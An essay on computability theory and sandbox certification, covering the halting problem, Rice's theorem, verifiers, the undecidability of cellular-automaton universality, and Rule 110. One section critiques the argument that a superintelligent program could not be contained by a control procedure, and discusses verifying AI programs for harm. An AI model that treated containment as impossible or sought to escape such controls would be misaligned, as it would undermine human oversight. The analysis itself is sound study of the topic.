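# Whether restricted computational environments can be certified as unable to perform arbitrary computation

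## What counts as arbitrary computation, and what a certificate would say

A restricted computational environment is a system that runs programs or processes data from outside parties but allows only a limited set of operations. Examples include configuration languages, the BPF format in which the Linux kernel accepts small programs from users, and the decoders that turn image files into pictures. Designers restrict these systems because they cannot trust whoever writes the input, and they hope that a system with few operations can do only what they intended.

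Environments meant to be restricted often turn out to be capable of arbitrary computation. Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues file formats, games and even single processor instructions that can run any program, though nobody designed them to. A system with that ability is called universal, or Turing-complete. Anyone who wants to rely on a restricted environment would therefore like a certificate: a proof, or the result of a trusted check, that the system or a program in it has some stated property. Which property to ask for and whether anyone could establish it are separate questions, and both require some theory.

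### Turing machines and universality

The usual standard for computation is the Turing machine. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a device with a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a fixed table gives the symbol to write, the move to make (one square left, one square right, or none), and the next state. Turing's first example has four states and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, with a blank square after each.

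Turing argued that a machine this simple can perform any computation by comparing it to a person calculating with pencil and paper. The person can take in only a few squares at a glance (9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are hard to tell apart without counting), has only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, and changes the page one symbol at a time. A machine with a finite table can copy each of those steps. Turing admitted that arguments of this kind are "appeals to intuition" and mathematically unsatisfactory. People have since become comfortable with his definition because rival definitions, built on quite different ideas, have turned out to describe the same set of functions.

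The same paper describes a universal machine. A machine's table is finite, so it can be written on a tape as a string of letters. Turing constructed a single machine that reads another machine's table from its tape and carries out that machine's run. At each step it finds the rule that matches the other machine's current state and symbol, and writes out the resulting configuration. This is an example of simulation, in which one system reproduces another's steps under a fixed translation of inputs and outputs. Simulations can be chained, so showing that a new system simulates one universal system is enough to prove that the new system is universal too.

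Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018), in *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, give a formal version. A language is Turing-complete if, for every function f that a Turing machine can compute, it has a program P with the following property: translate the input into the language's own terms, run P, translate the result back, and the outcome is f. The functions in question include those with no answer for some inputs, on which the machine runs for ever. The procedure that translates a computation into a system's starting state is its encoder, and the one that reads the answer back out is its decoder. (Cousot and colleagues attach the two names the other way round, because in their notation encoding means turning the language's own values into numbers.)

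The encoder and decoder have to be simple, since an encoder that did most of the calculation would let a very weak system pass as universal. Gwern, less formally, requires "some simple representation of input & output", and much depends on what counts as simple. For a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, each updating from its own state and its neighbours' states), it is not obvious what an output is. Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*, found no consensus on what universality means for cellular automata.

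### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

If a system is universal, no method can answer certain questions about all of its programs. The best known is whether a program ever stops. A ten-line program can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. A method that could tell whether any given program stops would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, on which mathematicians made little headway for more than 250 years.

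There is no such method. Suppose there were a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input x, and always reports correctly whether P stops on x. Then anyone could write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program P, uses H to find out whether P stops on its own text as input, and does the opposite. If H reports that P stops, D goes into an endless loop; if H reports that P runs for ever, D stops. Now run D on the text of D. If D stops, H must have reported that it runs for ever, and if D runs for ever, H must have reported that it stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own version concerned a slightly different question, whether a machine goes on printing digits for ever. From that he derived that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. The name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.)

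The argument requires only a language in which D can contain H, branch on H's output, and loop. If a language lacks any of these, the contradiction does not arise, so restricted languages might be easier to check than ordinary ones.

Halting is also not a special case. Consider any property of what programs compute, meaning a property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs and not on how its author wrote it. Call the property non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Now suppose that a program C could decide the property for every program. A program that never stops on any input either has the property or lacks it. Say it lacks it (if not, swap C's answers), and let G be some program that has it. To find out whether an arbitrary program P stops on input x, write a new program T that does two things in order:

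1. It runs P on x and throws the result away.
2. It runs G on whatever input T received, and returns G's result.

If P stops on x, T behaves exactly like G, so it has the property. If P does not stop on x, T never reaches its second step, so it behaves like the program that never stops and lacks the property. Running C on T's text would solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist either.

This is Rice's theorem, which Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for the sets of numbers that programs list. He put it in plain language as there being "no effective general method" for deciding such a property from a program. The result matters for sandboxes because G can be anything. If G deletes a file, and the deletion counts as part of the output, the same construction shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever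 delete a file.

People tend to overstate the theorem, though. Rice himself remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a person may well prove that a given program stops. The theorem also doesn't apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can read a program and determine whether it is shorter than a thousand lines, contains a loop instruction, or contains an instruction that deletes files.

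### Four claims that a certificate might make

People who want assurance about a sandbox often ask whether its language is Turing-complete. matklad (2024), in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, argues that "not Turing-complete" has become a stand-in for several useful properties that have little to do with it. He is right, and it helps to write the candidates down:

1. The system is not universal.
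2. Every program in it stops, on every input.
3. Every program in it stops within a stated budget of steps or seconds.
4. Every program in it has limited authority, where authority means what a program can read, change or contact outside itself.

If every program in an environment must run within a budget, every program stops. An environment where every program stops is not universal, because a universal one must be able to run machines that never stop. Neither implication holds in reverse.

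Showing that an environment is not universal does not show that its programs will stop, or stop soon. An environment whose only program is Turing's printer of alternating 0s and 1s is far from universal, yet that program runs for ever. A loop that counts a 64-bit counter up from zero and ends when the counter is full is certain to stop, but it goes round 2^64 times (about 1.8 × 10^19), which takes about 585 years at a billion steps a second. Every program in the configuration language Dhall also stops, but Haskell for all's *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* (2020), written by Dhall's author, concedes that one can write compact Dhall functions that would run for longer than the age of the universe. According to the post, the absence of Turing-completeness gives few safety guarantees by itself, and its value lies partly in what else a language must have got right to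 achieve it and partly in what it signals to the sort of user Dhall wants.

What an environment has the authority to do is separate from what it can compute. Suppose an environment has no loops or variables and only one command, which emails the contents of the password file to an address the user chooses. It is not universal, every program in it stops, and every program stops in well under a second. All three certificates would be true, yet any user could steal the contents of the password file. A universal machine with its own tape and no connection to anything else can carry out any computation, but apart from using electricity it changes nothing outside itself until somebody acts on its output.

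"No connection to anything else" is a strong condition. In Gwern's example, JavaScript in a web page steals passwords without leaving the browser. It uses Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells in the hardware by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. A certificate of limited authority that covers only the official commands would not rule out this attack.

Gwern argues that universality matters because designers who allow it give up provability. In a weaker language, it may be easy to prove that programs terminate, that they use bounded resources, or that two implementations of a protocol are equivalent. But not every question becomes easy in a weaker language. Rice pointed out that his result still holds when one allows only functions that give an answer for every input, and even when one allows only the primitive recursive functions, a restricted class whose computations always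 stop.

Even when a program always stops, it can be impossible to decide in general what it will do. Take any Turing machine M, and let Q be the program that, on input n, runs M for n steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. Q always stops, and the number of simulated steps is known in advance. But Q outputs 1 for some n exactly when M stops, so no general method can decide whether it ever does. The same difficulty applies to authority. If Q sends a file instead of outputting 1, it still always stops, but no general method can decide whether it would ever send the file. In practice, the way round this is to leave the sending operation out of the language, which can be checked from the language's definition without predicting what any program will do.

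### The finite-memory objection

A sceptic may object that real computers are not Turing machines, because a Turing machine's tape can always grow and a real computer's memory is fixed. A machine with 1 GB of memory holds 8 × 10^9 bits, so (counting its few registers as part of that memory) it can be in at most 2^(8 × 10^9) states. If it runs without further input, each state determines the next, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever. It is therefore a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, and we can decide whether it halts by running it and counting the steps. If the count passes the number of states, it will never halt.

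All of this is correct, and it is useful for small devices. A controller with 20 bits of state has about a million states, and a laptop can go through all of them almost instantly.

The procedure is useless for a gigabyte of memory, which has eight billion bits. Its step count could reach 2^(8 × 10^9), a number with about 2.4 billion decimal digits. A 64-bit counter needed 585 years, and every extra bit doubles the time, so a 100-bit counter would need about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The procedure also needs a second gigabyte just to hold its step count, so a machine could never run it on another machine of the same size. Methods that exploit the structure of a particular program can do far better, but they rely on that structure rather than on the memory being finite.

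The second problem with the objection is that it applies to every real computer. If finite memory makes a system non-universal, then no computer ever built is universal, and a certificate of non-universality would give the buyer no information because it would be equally true of a web server, a games console and a sandbox. People therefore use "universal" to describe an idealised system that keeps the real system's rules but has memory that can grow as needed. A proof of universality in that sense is a practical warning that the real system can run any program that fits in its memory. A useful proof of weakness must rest on the system's rules rather than the size of its memory.

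Deciding which limits belong to the rules takes some judgement. An SVG image file can be arbitrarily large, and Gwern counts SVG as universal because it can encode Rule 110, a universal cellular automaton. JPEG XL, another image format, can also express Rule 110, in about 50 bytes. But it appears to split images into squares of at most 1,024 pixels a side so that software can decode them in parallel, which severely limits what any automaton inside a square can compute. A bigger computer would not remove this limit, because it is part of the format.

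In *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, a comment thread on the Linux news site LWN, a programmer who signs as excors replied to Karellen (2019) that Turing-completeness is a distraction. The theory distinguishes only between finite and infinite, excors argued, while an engineer cares about a limit of seconds or milliseconds and finds a program that takes years as bad as one that never ends. This seems right to me as an objection to using non-universality in place of a time budget, and the 64-bit counter is an example of the same problem. It is less persuasive as a reason to ignore universality, which determines which general methods of checking can exist.

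### Sound and complete checkers

A checker, or verifier, is software that examines a program before the program runs and accepts or rejects it. The checker is sound for some property if it never accepts a program that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a program that has it. Users of a sandbox mostly care about soundness, while programmers care about completeness when the checker keeps rejecting their harmless code.

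Soundness alone is trivial to achieve by rejecting every program, and completeness alone by accepting every program. A checker that always gives a verdict and is both sound and complete accepts exactly the programs that have the property, so it decides the property. Rice's theorem rules this out for every non-trivial property of what programs in a universal language compute. Cousot and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for verifiers that answer either "true" or "don't know". They assume two mild conditions, that the verifier can prove at least something about every program and that whenever it proves a statement it also proves any weaker one. Such a verifier can be sound and complete only if each statement it deals with holds of all programs or of none.

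A checker can remain sound if it gives up completeness. For example, a checker for whether programs stop could accept only finite lists of instructions that each finish, with no backward jumps and no way for a routine to call itself. Every program it accepts must eventually reach the end of the list, so the checker is sound. But it also rejects a harmless loop that prints the numbers from one to ten. Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, conclude more generally that automated reasoning about software has to approximate. For a sandbox, it is safer to err towards rejection.

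Karellen argued that a verifier for a Turing-complete language can correctly classify many programs and reject those it cannot classify, though it will reject some safe and useful programs as a result. This was a response to readers who took the halting problem to show that such a verifier is impossible or useless. In reply, excors distinguished the language before verification from the language after it. The original language may be universal, but the verified language contains only the programs that the verifier accepts. If the verifier is sound for stopping, all of those programs stop, so the verified language is not universal. A certificate for such an environment therefore covers the language and the verifier together, and its reliability depends on the verifier's soundness.

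There is no fixed amount that a sound checker must reject, because there is no best checker. Cousot and colleagues show this by construction. A sound but incomplete checker rejects at least one good program. Adding a line that recognises the text of that program and accepts it produces a new checker that is still sound and accepts strictly more than the old one. The new checker is still incomplete, so one can repeat the process indefinitely. In practice, developers extend their checkers with more general reasoning, for which there is always room. Each extension is also new code, and a mistake in it can make the checker unsound.

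Cousot and colleagues also found a difference between checking a bound and finding one. No general method can find how many steps a program takes on input 0, if it stops at all, because the answer would reveal whether the program stops. But checking whether it stops on input 0 within a million steps only requires running it for up to a million steps. The same check works for any finite list of inputs. Metering, which counts a program's steps as it runs and cuts it off at a limit, relies on the fact that setting a limit makes the question answerable.

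## Why no general test for universality exists

Rice's theorem is about programs in a language that is already universal, whereas the designer of a restricted environment needs to know whether the environment itself is universal. If environments can be arbitrary software, the theorem also rules out a procedure that could decide this for any environment from its rules. An environment's interpreter is itself a program, and whether it can imitate every Turing machine depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs.

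Cellular automata have much simpler rules. A finite table listing the next state for every combination of neighbouring states describes each automaton completely. If there are two states and each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two immediate neighbours, the table has eight entries. Under the best-understood definition of universality, no algorithm can determine from the table, for every cellular automaton, whether it is universal. Some automata are also universal under one definition but not under another.

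### Building one automaton out of blocks of another

Comparing a cellular automaton with a Turing machine is awkward, because an automaton never halts and has no designated output. Comparing two automata is easier. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) gives a small example with two automata, Rule 4 and Rule 76, each a single row of black and white cells. White cells stay white in both. In Rule 4, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are white, while in Rule 76 it stays black unless both its neighbours are black.

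Rule 76 can run Rule 4 if each cell is doubled into two cells of the same colour. After Rule 76 runs, the row is read in pairs, and a pair counts as black only if both its cells are black. A lone black cell becomes a black pair. Each cell in that pair has a white neighbour, so the pair survives, as Rule 4 requires. Two adjacent black cells become a run of four. The middle two have black neighbours on both sides and turn white, so each pair has only one black cell left and counts as white. Rule 4 also turns both of the original cells white.

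An automaton is intrinsically universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension in roughly this way. Ollinger (2009), in *Intrinsically Universal Cellular Automata*, gives a precise definition. An automaton A is intrinsically universal if, for every automaton B, there are a block size m, a number of steps n and a sideways shift k with the following property. Group the cells of A into blocks of m, look only at every nth step, and correct for the shift. Then some of A's blocks correspond one to one with the states of B, and they change into one another exactly as B's rule prescribes. (The pairs in the example are looser than this, because several different pairs count as white.)

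Some automata meet this demand even though B may have far more states than A. Blocks can be as long as necessary, so a few states are enough to represent any number of others. Ollinger and Richard built an intrinsically universal automaton with four states, in which each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two immediate neighbours.

### Ollinger's theorem

In 2003 Ollinger proved that intrinsic universality is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take the table of an arbitrary cellular automaton and always report correctly whether the automaton has the property. He proved this by reduction, showing that such an algorithm would also solve a problem that Mazoyer and Rapaport had already proved undecidable.

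A periodic row repeats one finite pattern forever in both directions. A cellular automaton is nilpotent on periodic rows if every such row eventually turns entirely into one fixed state, which we can call dead. This is easy to check for any one row. A row that repeats every p cells continues to do so as the automaton runs, and there are only finitely many rows of that kind, so it must either die or enter a cycle. But there are infinitely many values of p, and no algorithm can decide for every automaton whether all periodic rows die.

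Theyssier's *How Common Can Be Universality for Cellular Automata?* describes Ollinger's construction, which mechanically converts any automaton A into a new automaton. If A is nilpotent on periodic rows, the new automaton is not universal; otherwise, it is intrinsically universal. An algorithm that recognised universality could therefore be applied to the new automaton to determine whether A is nilpotent on periodic rows.

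A simplified version shows why such a recipe is possible. Suppose the dead state of A spreads, so that a cell dies whenever one of its neighbours is dead. The construction gives every living cell a lower layer that runs A and an upper layer that runs an automaton U already known to be universal. When a cell's lower layer dies, the whole cell dies, including its upper layer.

- If A is not nilpotent, some periodic row never dies out completely. No cell in it can ever die, because the infection would repeat in every copy of the pattern and soon cover the row. With that row as its lower layer, U can run undisturbed for ever, so the two-layer automaton is universal.
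- If A is nilpotent, every periodic row of the two-layer automaton dies. Now suppose that it could simulate the trivial automaton in which no cell ever changes. An all-white row of the trivial automaton would become one block repeated for ever, and an all-black row would become a different block repeated for ever. Both of these are periodic rows, so both would end up dead and identical, whereas in the trivial automaton they stay different. An automaton that cannot simulate even the trivial one is certainly not universal.

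### Why a search can confirm universality but not its absence

The theorem rules out a search that would identify every non-universal automaton, but a search can still identify every universal one. To prove that an automaton is universal, it is enough to show that it simulates one already known to be universal, and a computer can search for such a simulation. Suppose the candidate has two states and the target is Ollinger and Richard's four-state automaton. There are 1,024 possible blocks of ten cells, so there are about 1.1 trillion ways to assign four different blocks to the four states. For each assignment, number of steps and shift, the computer can check the match completely, because what a block turns into depends on finitely many nearby cells. It can then try blocks of eleven cells, and so on. If the candidate is universal, the search will eventually find a simulation that proves it.

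If the candidate is not universal, the search never ends. Ollinger traces the undecidability to the size of the blocks, which can grow faster than any computable function of the automaton's table. If there were a computable limit on block size, one could search up to it and declare the automaton non-universal if nothing was found, which would decide the property. In the two-layer construction, a block must be at least as long as the shortest periodic pattern of A that survives, and no algorithm can bound that length.

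A search for simulations can show that an automaton is universal, but it can never certify that one is not. If the search finds no simulation using blocks of up to ten cells, one may still exist with blocks of eleven or a billion. Mathematical proof can certify many non-universal automata, but not all of them. A computer can list every theorem of a formal proof system. If the system contained a proof of non-universality for every non-universal automaton, running that list alongside the search would decide universality, which is impossible. So in any trustworthy proof system, some non-universal automata cannot be proved non-universal.

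Restricting the class of automata does not necessarily help. Theyssier studied captive automata, in which a cell may only take a state already present in its neighbourhood, a restriction like one a cautious designer might impose. He proved that almost all captive automata are intrinsically universal if the neighbourhood is large enough (five cells on either side is sufficient). "Almost all" means that the proportion that are universal tends to 100% as the number of states grows.

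The proof starts with a captive automaton B that is intrinsically universal and has n states. Any n states of a larger captive automaton form a small automaton of their own, because cells in those states can never leave them. In a randomly chosen table, this small automaton has a fixed chance λ of being a copy of B. Dividing the states into k separate groups of n gives k independent chances, so the probability that no group copies B is at most (1 − λ)^k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows.

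Theyssier also proved that universality remains undecidable for captive automata, even though few of them are non-universal. Those few are not all simple. For every non-universal captive automaton (with a large enough neighbourhood), there is another non-universal one that can simulate it but that it cannot simulate, so a designer cannot pick a strongest non-universal automaton.

### Definitions that involve an encoder or an observer

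An automaton may be able to run any Turing machine without being intrinsically universal, which requires simulating every other automaton. A sandbox user would want to know about such an automaton too. Rule 110 may be an example. Cook proved that it can simulate any Turing machine, but Ollinger lists its intrinsic universality as an open problem. A definition that covers such cases has to relate an automaton to a different kind of machine, which requires an encoder and a decoder.

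If the definition of universality puts no limits on the encoder and decoder, almost any system qualifies as universal. Cotler and colleagues describe an automaton that only shifts its whole row one cell to the left at each step. The encoder runs a universal Turing machine and writes its entire history into the row, one configuration after another. As the row shifts, the configurations reach a fixed reading point in order, so the automaton appears to be running the machine. In another of their examples, the automaton leaves its input alone and records the number of elapsed steps as a growing line of 1s. The decoder counts the 1s, runs the universal machine for that many steps, and reports the result.

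Delvenne and colleagues object that the sliding automaton "does not compute anything but just reads the memory". To fix this, they return to Turing's human calculator and take away the pencil and paper, so the person can only watch a system run. Since the person has finitely many states of mind, the definition represents them as a finite automaton, which observes at each step which of finitely many situations the system is in. The person also cannot set up an infinite row exactly, so a starting condition fixes only finitely many cells and leaves the others open.

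For a given starting condition and observer, one can ask whether the remaining cells can be filled in so that the observer accepts. Delvenne and colleagues call a system universal if this question is as hard as the halting problem, or more exactly, if every problem whose yes answers can be confirmed by a search can be translated into it. The sliding automaton fails this test because finitely many cells cannot hold an infinite history. Another advantage of the definition is that it does not require preparing a physical system with unlimited precision.

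Certifying that a system is non-universal in this sense would not guarantee that its long-run behaviour is decidable. Delvenne and colleagues construct a counterexample with infinitely many separate components, each of which displays a sequence of 0s and 1s. Component n can display any sequence if a universal Turing machine runs for ever on input n, but if the machine stops after k steps, the component cannot display k zeros in a row. An algorithm that could determine whether component n can display 0 for ever would solve the halting problem.

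Cotler and colleagues keep the encoder and decoder and limit what they may do. Their principle is that both must be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. They use it to define two properties:

- An automaton is locally universal if it can run a universal Turing machine in a finite region that grows as the machine uses more tape. There must be a computable function of the size of the machine's tape contents that limits the running time of the encoder and decoder. The row outside the region must hold a simple background pattern.
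- An automaton is globally universal if it can simulate every automaton of the same dimension, with an encoder and decoder that work locally and in the same way everywhere. This is a variant of intrinsic universality.

The time limit excludes both bogus examples. An encoder that writes out an endless history never finishes. A decoder that runs the machine itself may need an enormous number of steps to produce a short result, and the limit depends only on the length of that result.

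Every globally universal automaton is locally universal, but the reverse is false. For example, some reversible automata, in which each row has exactly one possible predecessor, can run a universal Turing machine but cannot simulate an automaton that destroys information. Cotler and colleagues also showed that Rule 110 is locally universal, with an encoder and decoder that run in polynomial time. Earlier proofs included no analysis of the work done by the encoder and decoder.

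The claim that the field had lacked a rigorous definition of local universality seems a little strong. Richard (2008) had already defined an automaton as Turing-universal if some fixed word appears in the row exactly when the simulated machine halts. His definition limits the encoder to memory that grows logarithmically with the input's length, which is far stricter than an arbitrary computable limit on time.

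The limit on the encoder's work matters for a security certificate, even though an attacker can spend months preparing an input on their own computer. It separates sandboxes that can perform a computation themselves from those that can only replay results the attacker computed beforehand. A universal sandbox is more dangerous because it can compute on data the attacker has never seen, such as a file on the victim's machine, and that computation has to take place inside the sandbox.

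### Automata on which the definitions disagree

In *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, Theyssier (2021) warns against assuming that every definition of "universal" has the same consequences. He likens this assumption to a paper on computational complexity that announced "Problem X is hard" and explained what "hard" meant only in the proof. He supports his warning by comparing automata on two kinds of prediction.

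Short-range prediction is the problem of finding a cell's state after t steps, given t and the states of all the cells that could affect it within that time. Running the automaton always gives the answer, and there is probably no quicker way if the problem is P-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Long-range prediction is the problem of determining whether a certain cell will ever reach a certain state from a given starting row. This is undecidable for an automaton that can carry out unbounded computation. Cook's proof for Rule 110 settled only the long-range problem. Neary and Woods later improved on it and showed that short-range prediction for Rule 110 is P-complete.

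In a freezing automaton, the states are ordered and a cell can only move down the order, so with four states a cell can change at most three times. Even so, there is a one-dimensional freezing automaton for which long-range prediction is undecidable, because the computation can always move on to cells it has not used yet. An engineer who builds something similar from storage that can be written only a few times could therefore be wrong to assume that it is too limited to be universal.

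Short-range prediction, however, is easy for every one-dimensional freezing automaton. Each cell changes only a few times, so its history over t steps can be recorded by writing down the time of each change, which takes about log t digits. A predictor can guess the histories of neighbouring cells one after another, check that they fit together, and discard the earlier ones, so it needs very little memory. Unless every polynomial-time problem can be solved in this way, which few researchers expect, these automata cannot do general computation efficiently. It would therefore be wrong to certify this environment as non-universal, but correct to certify that its behaviour over any stated number of steps can be predicted with little memory. The second certificate would probably be more useful to a customer who also imposes a time limit.

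Theyssier's shrinking-zone automaton has the opposite combination of strengths. It takes any other automaton F and runs it inside a zone between two walls. A single active cell, the head, travels back and forth across the zone, carrying out one step of F on each pass from left to right. Each time the head bounces off a wall, the zone loses a cell. A zone 1,000 cells wide therefore disappears after about 500 steps of F, which take roughly 500,000 steps of the new automaton. If short-range prediction is P-complete for F, it is also P-complete for the new automaton. But long-range prediction takes only polynomial time, because the cell being predicted stops changing within a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length.

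A certificate of non-universality would be true here but would offer little protection. An hour of guessing passwords or mining cryptocurrency is a bounded computation, and an attacker who needs more steps can supply a wider zone. The host's protection depends on the relation between input size and running time. An issuer could certify that relation directly, and the host could then limit the input size.

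A similar gap affects the popular method of proving universality by building logic gates out of a system's patterns and connecting them into circuits. Theyssier describes a two-dimensional automaton in which each cell takes the majority state of its neighbourhood, counting some neighbours' states as reversed. The automaton can simulate AND gates, OR gates and crossing wires, so it can evaluate any circuit, and short-range prediction is P-complete. But its gates work only once. From any repeating pattern it ends in a cycle of at most two steps, and it is not intrinsically universal. A two-dimensional automaton is intrinsically universal exactly when it can simulate reusable AND and OR gates. Showing that a file format contains working gates is therefore not enough to prove it universal without also showing that the gates can be reused or that the format can supply new ones without limit.

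Perhaps the most awkward case for a certifier is an automaton that is intrinsically universal but not universal by the definition of Delvenne and colleagues. Their definition is based on whether some way of filling in the unspecified cells would produce a given sequence of observations. One can build such an automaton by adding states to a universal one so that a fixed window of cells can display many more sequences, given a suitable starting row. The set of possible sequences then becomes so regular that an algorithm can decide every question about which ones can occur. The original computation still runs if the starting row is set up properly, but an observer who leaves part of the row unspecified can no longer distinguish it from the sequences the added states produce.

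Two certifiers could correctly apply different published definitions to this automaton and issue opposite certificates. A certificate of non-universality therefore has to name its definition, and the right choice depends on how much of the starting state an attacker can set. If the attacker can set all of it, the certifier should use a definition that lets the user do the same, such as local or intrinsic universality. If the attacker can set only part of it and has to leave the rest to chance, the definition with the open cells fits better.

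### The argument that nobody could contain a superintelligent program

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies these ideas to AI. It argues that computability theory makes it impossible to contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The paper describes the agent as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain R, a control procedure must stop it from acting whenever it would harm humans on input D, and let it act otherwise. The procedure must therefore be able to determine whether R will do harm on input D.

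Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. Their proof reuses the construction behind Rice's theorem, in which a program runs an arbitrary Turing machine T and then carries out a harmful action. Running T harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no connection to the outside world, so the program does harm exactly when T halts. To apply the result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans.

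The theorem is correct, but it does not by itself establish the conclusion about containment. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program and every input. Someone who wants to run one particular program needs a proof only about that program, and the argument does not show that such a proof is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the problem of harm to that of finding busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can find them for every size, and in 2016 about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

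The theorem's definition of containment also requires the control procedure to let every harmless program run. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious procedure that blocks any program it cannot prove safe, which would be sound but not complete. It also does not apply to a language that lacks the harmful operation. The proof depends on T being unable to affect anything outside itself, which is the condition a sandbox tries to create. That condition is hard for a useful AI system to meet, because its answers have to reach somebody, who may do harm by acting on them.

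Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, and that engineers use it in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would not belong to such a class, because people would want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would require a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. This prediction about what people will build may be right, but it does not follow from computability theory. It also has little bearing on image decoders or configuration languages, which belong to the restricted classes that Alfonseca and colleagues set aside.

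## Simple systems shown by construction to be universal

Simple rules alone do little to prevent a system from performing arbitrary computation, though designers who want a weak system usually start with them. One of the 256 simplest cellular automata is universal, and a computer with only one type of instruction can be too. People proved both results by working out how to build a computer inside the system.

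There are two ways to show that a simple system is universal. One is to find features of the system that can serve as the parts of a computer. Ali, Locasto and Smith, in *Weird Machines in Package Managers*, recommend looking for memory, conditional behaviour (an action that depends on what the memory holds) and a way to loop. The other is to show that the system can simulate something already known to be universal. This is often less work because researchers have already found very small universal systems. Rule 110 is a common choice, used in the constructions for SVG images, web stylesheets and package metadata.

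### Rule 110

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton on a single row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. This table defines it completely:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

LifeWiki's *OCA:Rule 110* explains that the rule is named after the bottom row of its table, 01101110, which is the binary form of 110. The table has eight entries, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^8 = 256 such tables.

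Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal, and Cook published a proof in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) states the rule in words: a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and every other cell stays the same. Starting from a single 1 among 0s, the rule produces 11, then 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

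The proof that Rule 110 is universal is a chain of simulations. In its current form, a clockwise Turing machine simulates an ordinary one, a cyclic tag system simulates the clockwise machine, and Rule 110 simulates the cyclic tag system. Cyclic tag systems come from Cook's original proof, and Neary and Woods added the clockwise machine later.

A clockwise Turing machine has a circular tape, and its head only moves clockwise. Before moving on, the head can write one symbol in its cell, or split the cell in two and write a symbol in each half, which lengthens the tape. The machine can easily simulate an ordinary Turing machine's moves to the right. To simulate a move to the left, it shifts every symbol one cell clockwise. For example, if the ring reads a b c d e and the head is on c, the ordinary machine might change c to x and move left onto b. The clockwise machine leaves a placeholder where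 c was, writes x over d, d over e, e over a and a over b, and finally writes b over the placeholder. The head is now on b, and the next cell clockwise contains x, as if the head had moved left. Each simulated move to the left takes a full trip around the tape.

A cyclic tag system has even less to work with. It has a word made of 0s and 1s, and a fixed list of further words, the appendants, with a marker on one of them. At each step it deletes the front symbol of the word. If that symbol was 1, it adds the marked appendant to the back of the word, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. The marker then moves to the next appendant, going back to the top after the last one. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, gives an example with the appendants 001, 01 and 11 and the starting word 011:

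1. The front symbol is 0, so the system deletes it and adds nothing. The word is now 11, and the marker moves from 001 to 01.
2. The front symbol is 1, so the system deletes it and adds 01. The word is now 101, and the marker moves to 11.
3. The front symbol is 1, so the system deletes it and adds 11. The word is now 0111, and the marker returns to 001.
4. The front symbol is 0, so the system deletes it. The word is now 111.

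A word that shrinks at the front and grows at the back behaves like a circular tape passing under a fixed head. Looking up entries in the Turing machine's table is harder, because the system's only internal state is the position of its marker. Neary's encoding therefore uses that position as memory. Each tape symbol becomes a long block of 0s with a single 1, so it triggers exactly one appendant, determined by the marker's position when the 1 comes up. The Turing machine's current state is also a block, and its length at the lookup stage is different for each state, so each state leaves the marker in a different place. State 2, for example, leaves it on appendant 180. The 1 in the block for symbol a comes one place later and triggers appendant 181, while the 1 for symbol b triggers 182. Each of these appendants contains the symbol to write and the next state. A Turing machine with ten states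 needs a list of 1,442 appendants.

The system must first single out the symbol under the head, because all the other tape symbols have to come through unchanged. It goes through the word repeatedly, marking every second unmarked symbol on each pass, until only one unmarked symbol is left. A marked symbol has its 1 in a different position, where it triggers an appendant that restores the symbol. A tape of 1,000 symbols needs about ten passes.

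The last link turns the cyclic tag system into moving patterns. Rule 110 has a regular background texture, the ether, in which small irregularities called gliders travel at constant speeds or stay still. Cotler and colleagues describe how Cook's construction uses them:

1. Stationary gliders in the middle of the row represent the word, with its front symbol at the right-hand end.
2. An endless stream of gliders arrives from the right. It represents the list of appendants, repeated for ever, and each appendant begins with a glider called a leader.
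3. The leader hits the front symbol and destroys it. If the symbol was 0, the collision changes the leader so that it wipes out the appendant behind it. If the symbol was 1, the appendant's gliders turn into moving data, which pass through the rest of the word without disturbing it.
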